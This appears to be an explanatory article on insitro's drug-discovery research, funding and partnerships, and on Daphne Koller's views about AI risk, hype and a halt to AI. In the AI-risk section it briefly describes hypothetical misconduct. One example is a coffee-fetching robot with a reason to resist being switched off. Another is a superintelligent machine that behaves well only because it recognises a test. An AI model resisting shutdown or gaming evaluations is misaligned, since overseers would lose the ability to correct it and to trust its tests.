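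At a diabetes conference in June, insitro (2026) reported that one dose of an siRNA against IRS1 in obese mice cut the gene's activity in the liver by 85 per cent, the production of new fat by 59 per cent and stored liver fat by 45 per cent after a month. In a 16-week study of mice with scarred livers, a blood marker linked to scarring fell by 37 per cent and one linked to the death of liver cells fell by 68 per cent. These markers are only indirect evidence about the scar tissue, which insitro was still analysing.

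In monkeys the silencing lasted 90 days and did not disturb blood sugar, which is reassuring because blocking insulin's signal could in principle cause diabetes. But patients would probably take such a drug for years, and many of them already have diabetes or are close to it.

CTRO-1013 would also have competition. *Single Dose of CIDEB siRNA Normalizes Liver Fat in MASLD* (Taubel, 2026) reports the first human trial of an siRNA against CIDEB, in which a single dose reduced liver fat by 58 to 80 per cent after 36 weeks and brought it to a normal level in 62 per cent of recipients. insitro argues that IRS1 also influences scarring independently of fat. If that holds in people, CTRO-1013 would have an advantage that liver fat measurements alone would not show.

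### Reading what genes do from photographs

Testing a gene such as IRS1 in its own set of dishes is slow, and a search for targets may involve thousands of genes. *A pooled Cell Painting CRISPR screening platform enables de novo inference* (Sivanandan, Leitmann and colleagues, 2025) described a way to test many genes together. Koller was one of the senior authors.

The researchers used lung cancer cells that make CRISPR's cutting enzyme. Viruses carried short guide sequences into the cells, each directing the enzyme to one gene. Growing all the cells together saves money and exposes every edit to the same conditions, but nobody can tell by looking which cell has lost which gene. The team stained five parts of the cells, including the nucleus and the mitochondria, which supply energy, and photographed them. To identify the edited gene, they then read the guide sequence inside each cell, one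 letter at a time, and matched it to the photograph.

In a first screen of 124 genes, conventional software measured 1,301 features of each photographed cell, such as the size of its nucleus. Sivanandan and colleagues averaged the features over all cells that had lost the same gene and calculated how similar the averages were for each pair of genes. They compared the results with STRING, a public database of known relationships between genes. When they compared a pair that STRING strongly links with a pair that it does not, the linked pair had more similar averages 84 per cent of the time. This was a fairly easy test, because the team had chosen genes known to change how cells look.

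For larger screens they used self-supervised learning, in which a neural network learns from images without labels. They trained the network to give matching descriptions to altered copies of the same image, so it had to pick up features of the cell and ignore incidental differences between the copies. The largest screen covered 1,640 genes, most of which code for proteins that a drug could plausibly act on. Without any information about what the genes do, the method grouped many that work together. It also separated genes that activate mTORC1, a protein complex that controls cell growth, from genes that inhibit it.

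The team then applied the network to another laboratory's images, from *A genome-wide atlas of human cell morphology* (2025), which covers more than 20,000 genes. The network found 2,812 genes whose loss visibly changed the cells, 2.5 times as many as standard image features had. It detected no change in the images for the other genes, roughly six in seven. In its press release, insitro (2025) described the result as 2.5 times more "functional gene relationships", but the figure counts single genes with a detectable effect. The result is good evidence that the network works on data from outside the laboratory that trained it.

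The screen led to one small discovery. Loss of either of two mitochondrial genes, AURKAIP1 and HSD17B10, appeared to reduce mTORC1 activity. The researchers knocked out each gene separately in new cells and measured a marker of that activity. The marker fell by about 2.4 standard deviations in both cases, compared with 0.3 for a gene the screen had not identified.

These results do not identify a treatment. The study tested the measuring technique on cells from a lung tumour, which did not model the diseases insitro wants to treat, so it leaves open whether an edit can move diseased cells towards health. The method also needs to distinguish individual cells. Sivanandan and colleagues write that this is difficult with neurons, whose long branches overlap, and with liver cells that grow in three dimensions. insitro's main programmes concern the nervous system and the liver. The screens only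 switched genes off, so they could miss targets that a drug would need to activate.

### Money, partners and the wait for a first trial

insitro had raised about $800 million by December 2025, including about $150 million from drug company partners. In June 2026 it gave the total as more than $750 million, with about $140 million from partners. Investors have therefore put in somewhere between $600 million and $650 million, of which $400 million came from a single round in 2021.

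In May 2025 insitro cut 22 per cent of its staff. About 65 people lost their jobs and about 230 remained, according to BioSpace's *Insitro Cuts 22% of Workforce, Extending Runway Into 2027* (2025). The savings were meant to let the company operate into 2027 and be ready for human trials in 2026. Koller blamed the state of the markets and called the day one of her hardest as a chief executive. Funding was scarce, and BioPharma Dive reported that three other biotechnology companies announced cuts at the same time, including one that dismissed 95 per cent of its staff.

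insitro's partnerships have lasted, but they have yet to produce a drug tested in patients. The first, with Gilead in 2019, focused on the liver disease MASH. insitro still lists Gilead as a partner, though its 2026 announcements mention no drug candidate from that work. Bristol Myers Squibb agreed in 2020 to work with insitro on treatments for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement, and has since expanded the agreement to more targets. In October 2024 Lilly gave insitro an option to use Lilly's technology for delivering siRNA to the liver in two drugs. The two companies also agreed to develop an antibody together, which insitro would take through clinical trials.

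insitro's newest partner is AstraZeneca, which announced an agreement on MASH and heart muscle diseases on 15 October 2026. insitro receives $40 million at the start, up to about $1.46 billion more if its work meets development and sales goals, and a single-digit percentage of sales (Wingrove, 2026, *AstraZeneca strikes $40 million AI drug discovery deal with insitro*). insitro will study the causes of these diseases and develop drug candidates, and AstraZeneca will run and pay for the trials. AstraZeneca evidently thinks the method is worth trying, but the guaranteed payment is less than 3 per cent of the possible total before royalties, and most of the money depends on results that are years away.

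According to insitro's biography of Koller, TIME put her on its 2024 list of the 100 most influential people in AI. Insitro had not started a clinical trial by then, and none of its nine programmes had entered one by early December 2026. Besides CTRO-1013, the programmes include a treatment for ALS and one aimed at brown fat, a tissue that burns energy to produce heat. In February 2026, insitro reported that silencing the brown fat target made obese mice lose 15 per cent of their weight in four weeks. The company also says its ALS treatment could change the course of the disease in 97 per cent of patients. That figure matches the share of ALS patients whose nerve cells contain clumps of a protein called TDP-43, so it probably describes how many patients might be suitable for the drug rather than how many would benefit.

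When insitro signed the Lilly agreements in 2024, it hoped to begin its first trial in 2026, eight years after its founding, according to Endpoints News' *AI biotech insitro partners with Lilly on metabolic disease drugs*. In June 2026 it still expected CTRO-1013 to enter trials that year, but by September it had moved the date to early 2027. Its new chief medical officer, Hideo Makimura, previously led the first human trial of another siRNA for MASH at Johnson & Johnson.

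A delay of a few months is common in drug development, but at least one AI drug company is much further ahead. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine gave the first patient a dose in a phase III trial, normally the last stage before a company seeks approval (Insilico Medicine, 2026). The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and Insilico used AI to choose the target and design the molecule.

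## Koller's public views on what AI can do and what its risks are

Koller has said that people oversell AI, that its present harms are more pressing than existential risk, and that halting it would be wrong. Existential risk from AI is the possibility that it causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. These claims are independent of one another. For example, someone could think that companies oversell today's AI and still want a halt before they build something more dangerous. Koller's remarks on existential risk and on a halt date from 2018 to 2020, while her warnings about overselling are mostly more recent.

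### Human-level AI and the control problem

In *Architects of Intelligence*, a book of interviews with 23 AI researchers and entrepreneurs, Ford (2018) asked Koller how far off human-level AI was. She would not give a date, saying that it needed several breakthroughs and that someone might have the right idea next month or in 150 years. She said engineers still had to train each network for one task, and often had to redesign it for the next. Training also took far more examples than a person needs. Someone who has never used a dishwasher can learn how in about five minutes, she said, and no robot came close to that. She expected decades of engineering even after a breakthrough.

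Ford then raised the control problem, the concern that a superintelligent machine might set its own goals or carry out people's goals in harmful ways. Koller called the concern "premature" because nobody knew what such an intelligence would be like or what would determine its goals. She added that people would have to engineer it, so it would not appear suddenly. She thought researchers should plan safeguards once they had worked out its key components. Koller gave much the same answer on Lex Fridman's podcast, in an episode recorded before the COVID-19 pandemic. She said human-level AI was "still very far away" and that protections against it were speculative when researchers could not yet see even its basic structure.

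Both interviews predate ChatGPT, and much of Koller's argument is now out of date. One general-purpose model can now write software, interpret images and prove new theorems, and it often picks up a new task from instructions or a few examples. Koller did tell Ford that the decisive step might already have happened without anyone recognising it. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, dates from 2017. These models only partly fit her picture of an engineered system, because engineers design the network and its training but do not plan many of the resulting abilities. If today's models contain some of the key components of human-level AI, then by her own test planning is no longer premature.

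She also asked why machines would care about exterminating humans. The usual reply is that they could be dangerous without malice. Stuart Russell, with whom she worked at Berkeley, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot fetch coffee once it is off. Researchers disagree about how far real systems will behave this way.

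### Present harms and the distraction argument

Koller was more worried about the AI that already existed. Fridman asked whether people could get into trouble with much dumber systems, and she said they already had. In a complicated system that nobody fully understands, a small change can cause a large failure, as has happened with software in the financial markets. She thought AI made this problem worse.

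Her main technical worry was that AI models can be confident when they are wrong. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that answers it gives a probability of 0.8 are correct about 80 per cent of the time. Neural networks are often poorly calibrated, and they tend to become less accurate and more confident as cases differ more from their training data. Koller said such an error could kill an unusual patient if no doctor was checking the answer. One partial remedy is to train several networks on different parts of the data and compare their answers. If five networks put a patient's chance of a disease at 0.9, 0.2, 0.6, 0.95 and 0.3, their disagreement is a better guide than their average of 0.59, and a doctor should take over. She also wanted developers to test a self-driving car in 50 or 100 settings quite unlike those in its training.

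She discussed a wider range of harms with Ford. She described a 2017 conference talk on how models amplify the racism and sexism in their training data, and called these "real risks". She expected AI to take many jobs, including stacking supermarket shelves within five or ten years, and wanted more investment in education before anyone resorted to a universal basic income. She also expected self-driving taxis to appear in some places in about five years. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, but people still stack most supermarket shelves.

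Koller thought AI made hacking and weapons more dangerous without creating a new kind of danger. She considered a synthetic version of smallpox far more likely than killer drones to kill many people quickly. That comparison is harder to make now, because AI developers test whether their own models could help someone build a biological weapon.

When Ford and Fridman asked Koller about superintelligence, she said that bias deserved attention "today" and that it was too early to plan for superintelligence. She did not go as far in either interview as other critics who argue that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. The summary of a later interview, the World Economic Forum's *What's next for data driven medicine*, does use the word "distract", but about hype drawing attention away from AI's real impact.

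The best evidence on the distraction argument counts against it. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, some of whom read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. These readers became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which participants found more concerning overall. The experiments measured worry shortly after people read a headline, so they do not show whether the two concerns compete for research money or legislators' time.

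Another reply is that present and future harms share some causes. Developers may reward the wrong behaviour in training, or test a system under conditions unlike those in which it is used. Koller's remedies would then help with both kinds, as would the better ways she has called for to see how a system reaches its answers. Russell wants machines to be uncertain about what people want, so that they have a reason to accept correction. But the overlap is only partial. More data about women would not help control a superintelligent machine, and such a machine might behave well in a test because it recognised the test.

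### The case against halting AI

Ford asked whether the benefits of AI would outweigh its risks. Koller said they would, and added that "stopping progress by stopping technology is the wrong approach". If one party stops, she argued, another will carry on, and its intentions may be much worse. She opposed regulation partly because other governments also had the technology, some of them with fewer scruples, and partly because she thought the US government understood AI too poorly to regulate it. She wanted the government to invest in science and education and to make medical data easier to share, with patients' records open to researchers unless the patient opts out.

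This is a good argument against one company or country stopping alone. It depends on the others carrying on, which an agreement binding every serious developer would prevent. Each developer might prefer such an agreement to a race, even if none would stop first. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking all laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose the pause if the laboratories refused. The laboratories carried on and governments did not step in. Koller was therefore right to doubt voluntary restraint, but nobody has yet tried a binding agreement.

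Biology has a more encouraging precedent. In 1974 leading molecular biologists called for a halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers largely observed the halt until the following year, when attendees at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules. But they were a small academic community with little money at stake, whereas AI companies and governments compete for enormous commercial and military advantages. An AI agreement would need inspections. The largest training runs require data centres that are hard to hide, but better algorithms let developers achieve more with smaller data centres.

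Koller accepts strict rules in her own industry. She told the World Economic Forum that drug discovery is slow partly because governments regulate it, "and for good reason", since a company has to make sure that a medicine will not kill people. A similar rule for AI would require developers to show that a system was safe before releasing it, but would not stop research. Her argument against a halt would be much weaker against such a rule, though her doubts about the government's competence would still apply.

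### Hype and poor data

By 2024 Koller was more concerned about people who expected too much of AI. She called the hype "potentially destructive" in Endpoints News' *Q&A*. The World Economic Forum interviewed her the same year, when it named AI for scientific discovery one of its top ten emerging technologies. She recalled that AI had gone through several winters, periods when funding and interest fell after researchers failed to keep their promises. When she finished her doctorate, AI had such a poor reputation that researchers called their work "cognitive computing" or something else. She said the new boom was different because AI had delivered real value, but that the hype still exceeded that value and could bring on another winter.

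No AI winter had come by late 2026, and AI had become far more capable. Her more lasting complaint was that leaders treat AI as a "magic wand" to wave over a pile of data. A more powerful model does not solve this problem, because it is better at picking up subtle flaws in the data as well as subtle signals. insitro therefore starts with simple checks, such as whether a measurement depends on the day it was taken or the machine that produced it. She also recommended testing a medical model on patients from a hospital that supplied none of its training data.

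Biased data can harm patients even when a model looks accurate. If 80 per cent of the patients in a data set are men, a model might be right for 95 per cent of the men and 75 per cent of the women. It would score 91 per cent on data with the same mix, even though it is wrong for one woman in four. Koller said that most clinical data still centre on men, partly because the menstrual cycle makes studies of women more complicated, and that many drugs therefore work less well for women. In other cases women get too high a dose. In 2013, for example, the US drug regulator halved the recommended dose of the sleeping pill zolpidem for women because their bodies clear it more slowly.

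She remained optimistic about AI itself. She expected drugs with a significant contribution from AI to be in clinical development within five years. This was a safe forecast, as Insilico was already testing its lung drug in patients. Fortune's *Why two-time founder and MacArthur Genius Daphne Koller sees a future* (2025) reports that she looked forward to people who "create together with the machines".

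### The 2026 essay on drug discovery

In August 2026 Koller used the magic wand metaphor again in *Drug Discovery Has No Magic Wands*, an essay about her own industry. She expects AI to transform human health eventually but argues that it cannot find cures in existing knowledge, because researchers know too little about disease. She says they first have to measure how human cells respond to deliberate changes.

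insitro makes such measurements for its partners and its own drugs, so Koller has a financial interest in this conclusion. The essay launched the company's own publication, which will also promote its technology, according to insitro's *Introducing Deep Phenotype*. It also ran in a newsletter from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, known as a16z, as Sina's *机器学习先驱Daphne Koller警告：AI制药不是魔法棒* (2026) reported. a16z led an earlier funding round for insitro and took a seat on its board. A companion article, Deep Phenotype's *Sources & Evidence*, gives the origin of each figure and labels the company's own estimates.

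Koller starts from the premise that more than 90 per cent of drugs that enter clinical trials fail, mostly because they do not work well enough. The companion cites an analysis of over 21,000 compounds in which 13.8 per cent succeeded, so closer to 86 per cent failed. The evidence on why drugs fail comes from a study of 640 drugs in late-stage trials, of which 54 per cent failed. Of those failures, 57 per cent were due to lack of efficacy, 22 per cent to commercial reasons and 17 per cent to safety. Lack of efficacy therefore stopped about 197 of the 640 drugs, or 31 per cent.

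A drug can fail to show efficacy even when the company chose the right target, because too little of it reached the diseased tissue or the trial had too few patients. Deep Phenotype acknowledges this, and nobody has measured how many failures each cause explains. Companies can also make large gains without new AI. After AstraZeneca imposed stricter checks on targets, drug exposure and the choice of patients, the share of its drug candidates that completed phase III rose from 4 to 19 per cent. The company attributed most of its remaining failures to wrong ideas about the disease, which supports Koller, but this was its own interpretation.

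Her second premise is that a lack of knowledge about disease holds back drug discovery. She divides drug discovery into finding a mechanism that drives the disease, making a drug that acts on it, and testing the drug in patients. She says AI has helped most with making the drug. Meanwhile, companies have concentrated on familiar targets. The number of active drug programmes rose from about 11,000 in 2015 to 21,000 in 2024, but the number of new targets fell from around 100 a year before the pandemic to 30 in 2024. The fall may be less steep than it looks, since about 350 new targets entered development between 2020 and 2024, an average of 70 a year. Companies may also prefer familiar targets because they are a safer investment, regardless of how well scientists understand the others.

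Shaywitz (2026), in *AI in Drug R&D*, largely agrees with Koller. He and his colleagues calculated that better success rates in trials, especially around phase II, would help drug development more than equal improvements elsewhere. But he points out that a good prediction does not always require understanding the mechanism. A reliable biomarker, a measurable sign of how a disease will develop, can be useful before anyone can explain it. Koller would presumably reply that a drug is an intervention, so a correlation is not enough. Sina recounts that insitro once dropped a target with a strong signal because the data behind it did not establish a cause.

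Her third premise, that researchers have about a thousand times too little data, is insitro's own estimate. The company multiplies the genes that code for proteins by the number of human cell types, for which one atlas gives 475:

19,400 genes × 475 cell types ≈ 9.2 million experiments

It compares this with roughly 10,000 distinct changes that researchers have already tested. The comparison is uneven because only the 9.2 million figure includes a gene again for every cell type. One data set from 2025 covers all the protein-coding genes in two cell lines, or about 39,000 combinations of gene and cell line. A larger set from 2026 spans 16 kinds of cells. If it covers nearly every gene in each, it adds about 300,000 combinations and reduces the gap to less than thirtyfold. However, most of these cells are laboratory lines that poorly represent diseased tissue, and testing genes in pairs would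 require some 90 billion experiments. The data clearly fall short, but the thousandfold gap depends on what one counts.

Koller contrasts this with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Proteins fold in similar ways across species, so AlphaFold could learn from all of them. Alzheimer's disease is much more specific to humans. The two most widely used mouse models reproduce only about 30 per cent of the protein changes that patients have.

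The essay's last main figure, that AI can remove only 11 to 17 per cent of the development timeline, is also insitro's own. It starts from published averages for the time between choosing a drug candidate and launching the drug, then assumes how much of each part AI could save:

| Part of the timeline | Months | AI could remove | Months saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation for human trials | 12 | 10–25% | 1.2–3.0 |
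| Running the trials | 26 | 40–60% | 10.4–15.6 |
| Treating and following patients | 54 | 0% | 0 |
| Regulatory review | 16 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 108 | 11–17% | 11.6–18.6 |

If treating and following patients takes 40 per cent of the total instead of 50, the saving rises to between 15 and 23 per cent. The estimate also leaves out the years companies spend finding a target and designing a molecule. More importantly, it measures only how quickly one drug moves through development and does not account for how many drugs succeed. At a success rate of 13.8 per cent, a company needs about seven candidates for each approved drug. Doubling the rate would cut that to fewer than four and save far more than faster paperwork could. Koller hopes to achieve this improvement with better targets.

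Some AI developers believe that much more capable systems could overcome these limits. According to Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon*, they are racing to build self-improving models because they assume that a problem as hard as cancer requires superintelligence. Such a system might design the missing experiments itself. Koller answers that AI improves fastest where feedback is quick and cheap. A programmer finds out within seconds whether code runs, but a trial may take years, and more computing power would not make Alzheimer's disease progress faster.

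Her answer is convincing for the final test in patients, but less so for the search that precedes it. A capable system would not need to run all 9.2 million experiments if it could predict most results from a well-chosen few. Koller's own module networks needed less data because they grouped similar genes. Medical records also provide decades of outcomes without further waiting, although records alone rarely show what caused those outcomes.

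OpenAI's results from November 2026 mainly concern making drugs. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that the company's general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Specialised models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. In laboratory tests, about 11 per cent of the designs bound to their targets, and there was some evidence of binding for all five targets. The researchers already had the targets, so the results do not show that AI can choose one. Koller had made the same distinction about AlphaFold in June. According to *insitro Founder and CEO Daphne Koller at Semafor Tech* (2026), she said that a designed protein is not yet a drug, because for most diseases nobody knows where to intervene.

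But the same results count against her 2018 view that AI could not transfer skills between tasks, since OpenAI did not build these models specifically for biology. If the models prove equally good at planning experiments, researchers may need far fewer measurements than insitro estimates, but would still have to wait for results in patients.
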